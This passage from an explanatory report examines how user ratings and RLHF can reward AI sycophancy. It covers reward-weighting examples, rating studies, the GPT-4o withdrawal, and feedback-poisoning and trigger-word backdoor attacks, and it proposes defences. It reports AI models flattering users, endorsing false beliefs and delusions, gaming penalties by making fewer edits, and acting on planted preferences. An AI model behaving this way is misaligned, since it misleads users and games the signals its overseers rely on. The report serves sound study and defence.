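| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| One third | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The developer can make the flattering answer win without changing the weight on approval. Suppose the main signal has a weight of 0.7 and approval 0.3, and the candid answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. The developer then adds a third signal, such as whether the answer uses recent information, and takes its weight of 0.15 from the main signal. Both answers do equally well on the new signal, so the other two decide the result, and the flattering answer now wins on those by 0.60 to 0.59. A team that tested the new signal only for recency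 would see an improvement and miss the shift toward flattery.

The effect also depends on how hard training pushes the model towards high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this with a standard formula for the ideal result of training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the push, e is about 2.718, and ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose the model initially flatters 20% of the time, and approval has a weight of 0.5, which gives flattery a lead of 0.10. The model then flatters 40% of the time with β at 10, and 83% of the time with β at 30. If approval has a weight of only 0.2 and β is still 30, flattery falls from the initial 20% to about 2%.

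Developers should read the highest-scoring answers as well as compare averages, because flattery can become more common even when candid answers score higher on average. Suppose every candid answer scores 0.7, while 90% of flattering answers score 0.6 and the other 10% score 1.0, for an average of 0.64. A gentle push toward higher scores makes flattery slightly rarer, but a strong one (β = 20) favors the few top-scoring answers so heavily that flattery rises from 20% to 91% of answers.

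Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement with users' false beliefs, and that this changed the model's behaviour in every setup they tried. They propose subtracting from the reward the smallest penalty for agreement that stops sycophancy from rising during training. The penalty would not remove any sycophancy the model had before this training, and someone would have to identify which of the users' beliefs are false.

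### Do people rate flattery higher?

Experiments mostly find that sycophantic replies affect users, although the size of the effect depends on what researchers compare them with. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where other people had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some participants got replies that took their side, and others got replies that disapproved of their actions.

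Participants rated the quality of the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher. After discussing their own conflicts, those who used the flattering chatbot were 13% more inclined to use it again, 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on judgement were larger for imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

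However, according to the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the disapproving chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in ratings may therefore show that people dislike condemnation, not candid advice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

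In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that had the same instructions on tone. In one of their studies, 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with about 33% if they had no preference. They mostly chose it because it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not because they thought it gave better advice. In another study, people rated the flattering chatbot higher than the neutral one for emotional support but not for practical information. A benefits team might therefore get a more useful answer by asking "Do you know what to do next?" than by asking whether people liked the reply.

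Flattery may also do less damage to people's judgement when the comparison is with a neutral chatbot. In a further study with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one flattering conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The study didn't measure willingness to apologise, so it doesn't directly contradict Cheng and colleagues.

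Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used the flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 on a seven-point scale) than those who used the neutral one (5.70). The difference was small, and they spent no less time with other people. But they found their chatbot more helpful throughout, and felt increasingly understood by it. Replacing thumbs ratings with long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised, might therefore still reward flattery. Return visits aren't an independent check either, because people intend to return to a chatbot that flatters them. Users' preferences and daily visits in the GPT-4o tests could therefore agree and both be misleading.

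More flattery doesn't always earn better ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one OpenAI model. One was told to put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two were told to flatter users to different degrees. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still answered correctly 82% of the time, the one without special instructions 60%, and the most flattering one 9%.

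Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four chatbots. People rated their satisfaction with the accurate version 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. The flattering versions' ratings did not differ significantly from the ordinary version's. A developer that relied on such ratings could reject a more accurate model and fail to notice a far less accurate one. The evidence for this is indirect because the ratings and accuracy scores came from different tasks, and the samples were small, with only about 50 people using each version. People may also have rated the accurate version lower because it seemed cold. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the versions in how often people changed their opinions, or in the quality of emails that another 198 people revised with the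 chatbots' help.

Flattery matters more when people are trying to learn. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gave novices a problem-solving task and compared an assistant that echoed their beliefs with one that corrected them. The agreeable assistant misled the novices. A beginner who thinks the assistant is confirming a sound method has little reason to give it a bad rating.

### When users want a model that may harm them

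OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The new model was less likely to validate users and more likely to challenge delusions, but some people found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. After many requests from paying customers, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal, ITPro reported.

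On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026). It said it had earlier brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move creative work elsewhere and preferred its warmth. It also said that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could still be several hundred thousand people, and the figure doesn't show that everyone else was happy with the replacement, since some may have left. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published a few days before the retirement, described people trying to recreate the model.

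There is a good case for deferring to users here. They knew which projects depended on GPT-4o, and OpenAI evidently didn't. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes some people who credited the chatbot's validation with improvements in their mental health. A company that overrules such people has to claim that it understands their interests better than they do, after one brief look at their conversations or none, and it may be wrong. Withdrawing something a lonely person relies on can also cause harm, particularly without warning.

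The case against deferring to users' approval is that flattery can affect the judgement they rely on when they rate a chatbot. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced that they made a great mathematical discovery will probably rate it highly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. This doesn't establish how common such crises are or how many of them ChatGPT caused. But OpenAI's analysis, after GPT-5's release, found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. Whether all or none of them gave the chatbot the highest rating, the average would barely change.

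The people who asked for GPT-4o back were also an unrepresentative group of users. Non-response bias is severe when the people a product has harmed most are ill or dead, and their partners and parents have no rating button. A company that earns money from heavy use also has a reason to describe allowing it as respect for users' choices.

Developers can resolve some of this conflict by separating warmth from agreement. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the content of the reply affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but friendly, informal wording had no significant effect on either. A developer can therefore let users choose a warm tone without letting them choose a model that endorses their delusions, roughly as OpenAI did with its style controls. The developer should still test whether the warmer setting also makes the model agree more. A choice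 of tone won't satisfy users who want the agreement itself. The argument for deferring to them is strongest when the belief is harmless, such as confidence in a first novel, and weakest when acting on it could injure them or someone else.

Subscribers' feedback could show that they needed time to move their work, but not that GPT-4o was safe for everyone else. OpenAI should have asked subscribers how much time they needed before it first withdrew the model.

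### Coordinated ratings and planted feedback

People can also give insincere feedback to promote a product, damage a competitor or spread a false claim. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examined how feedback from some users could plant false information in a model that everyone uses.

Such campaigns are easier when few users leave ratings. Suppose 1,000 honest users each rate the benefits chatbot once in a month, and half of them approve. If 20 accounts each add 50 thumbs-up, approval rises from 50% to 75%. If the team counted only one rating per account, approval would be 51%. The organisers could get around this limit by opening 1,000 accounts, so the team should also give little weight to new accounts with no ordinary use.

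A model trained on planted preferences may act on them only some of the time. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested training data in which 10% of the preference pairs favoured negative remarks about AI. After training with DPO, two models preferred the planted answer in nearly all of those pairs, but on new prompts about AI, one made negative remarks 30% of the time and the other 7%. An attacker would struggle to supply 10% of a large developer's data, but could more easily supply 10% of the data on a rare topic, such as a small company.

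These attacks can be hard to spot. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes earlier work in which reversed preference labels made a model write unusually long answers, but only when a prompt began with a particular word. A general quality test would probably never include that word. Reading the data may not reveal an attack either. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) includes a category of attacks in which the poisoned examples have to look correct to a human inspector.

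A team can combine several defences:

- Ask randomly chosen users for ratings, and keep these separate from ratings that anyone can volunteer. Organisers can't easily choose who receives a request.
- Check factual corrections against an independent source before training on them, however many people send the same one.
- Limit how much any account, group of similar accounts or short period can contribute to the training data on one topic.
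- Hold new feedback back for a while and look for sudden changes in volume, wording or the mix of accounts.
- Record which feedback went into each version, so that the team can remove a bad batch and retrain.
- Compare the new model's answers with the old one's on topics where feedback has surged.

Each defence can also suppress honest feedback. The 40 claimants who reported an out-of-date form would look much like a campaign because they sent similar messages in the same week. The team should therefore treat a surge as a reason to investigate sooner, not as proof that the reports are true or false. Whether to change a deadline depends on whether the reports are correct, not on how many there are, so a single correct report can be enough.

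### What ratings can decide

Ratings are good evidence when users can judge the result at the time, the result mainly affects them, and the team can easily reverse the change. If any of these is missing, the team needs another source:

| Decision | What ratings can contribute | What else the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Make answers shorter or plainer | Which version people find easier to use | A check that no important facts have gone missing |
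| Make the tone warmer | Which tone people like | A test of whether the model now agrees with more false beliefs |
| Change a deadline or rule | Which answers to check first | The official rules |
| Judge whether advice worked | Whether people felt helped | The result of the claim, weeks later |
| Train the model on approval | Preferences about style | Separate scores for accuracy and sycophancy, and a limit on the weight of approval |
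| Release a new version | Warning of an obvious decline | Tests for known faults, and the findings of expert testers |
| Withdraw a model | What people use it for and how much notice they need | Evidence of harm, including from clinicians, families and people who stopped using it |

Outcomes can also mislead if the team measures the wrong one, as Cursor found when its Composer model avoided penalties by making fewer edits. But an outcome such as whether the office accepts a claim doesn't depend on whether the claimant enjoyed the conversation.

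When users rate a new version highly but testers have concerns about it, the team should measure what worries the testers before releasing it. Suppose users rate a new version of a benefits chatbot higher than the old one, but a welfare adviser thinks it has become too agreeable. The team could write 100 questions that each contain a mistaken belief, such as "My savings don't count because they're in my son's name, do they?", and put them to both versions. If the old version endorses 10 of the mistakes and the new one endorses 30, the difference is too large to attribute to chance, and the team should delay the release despite the higher ratings.
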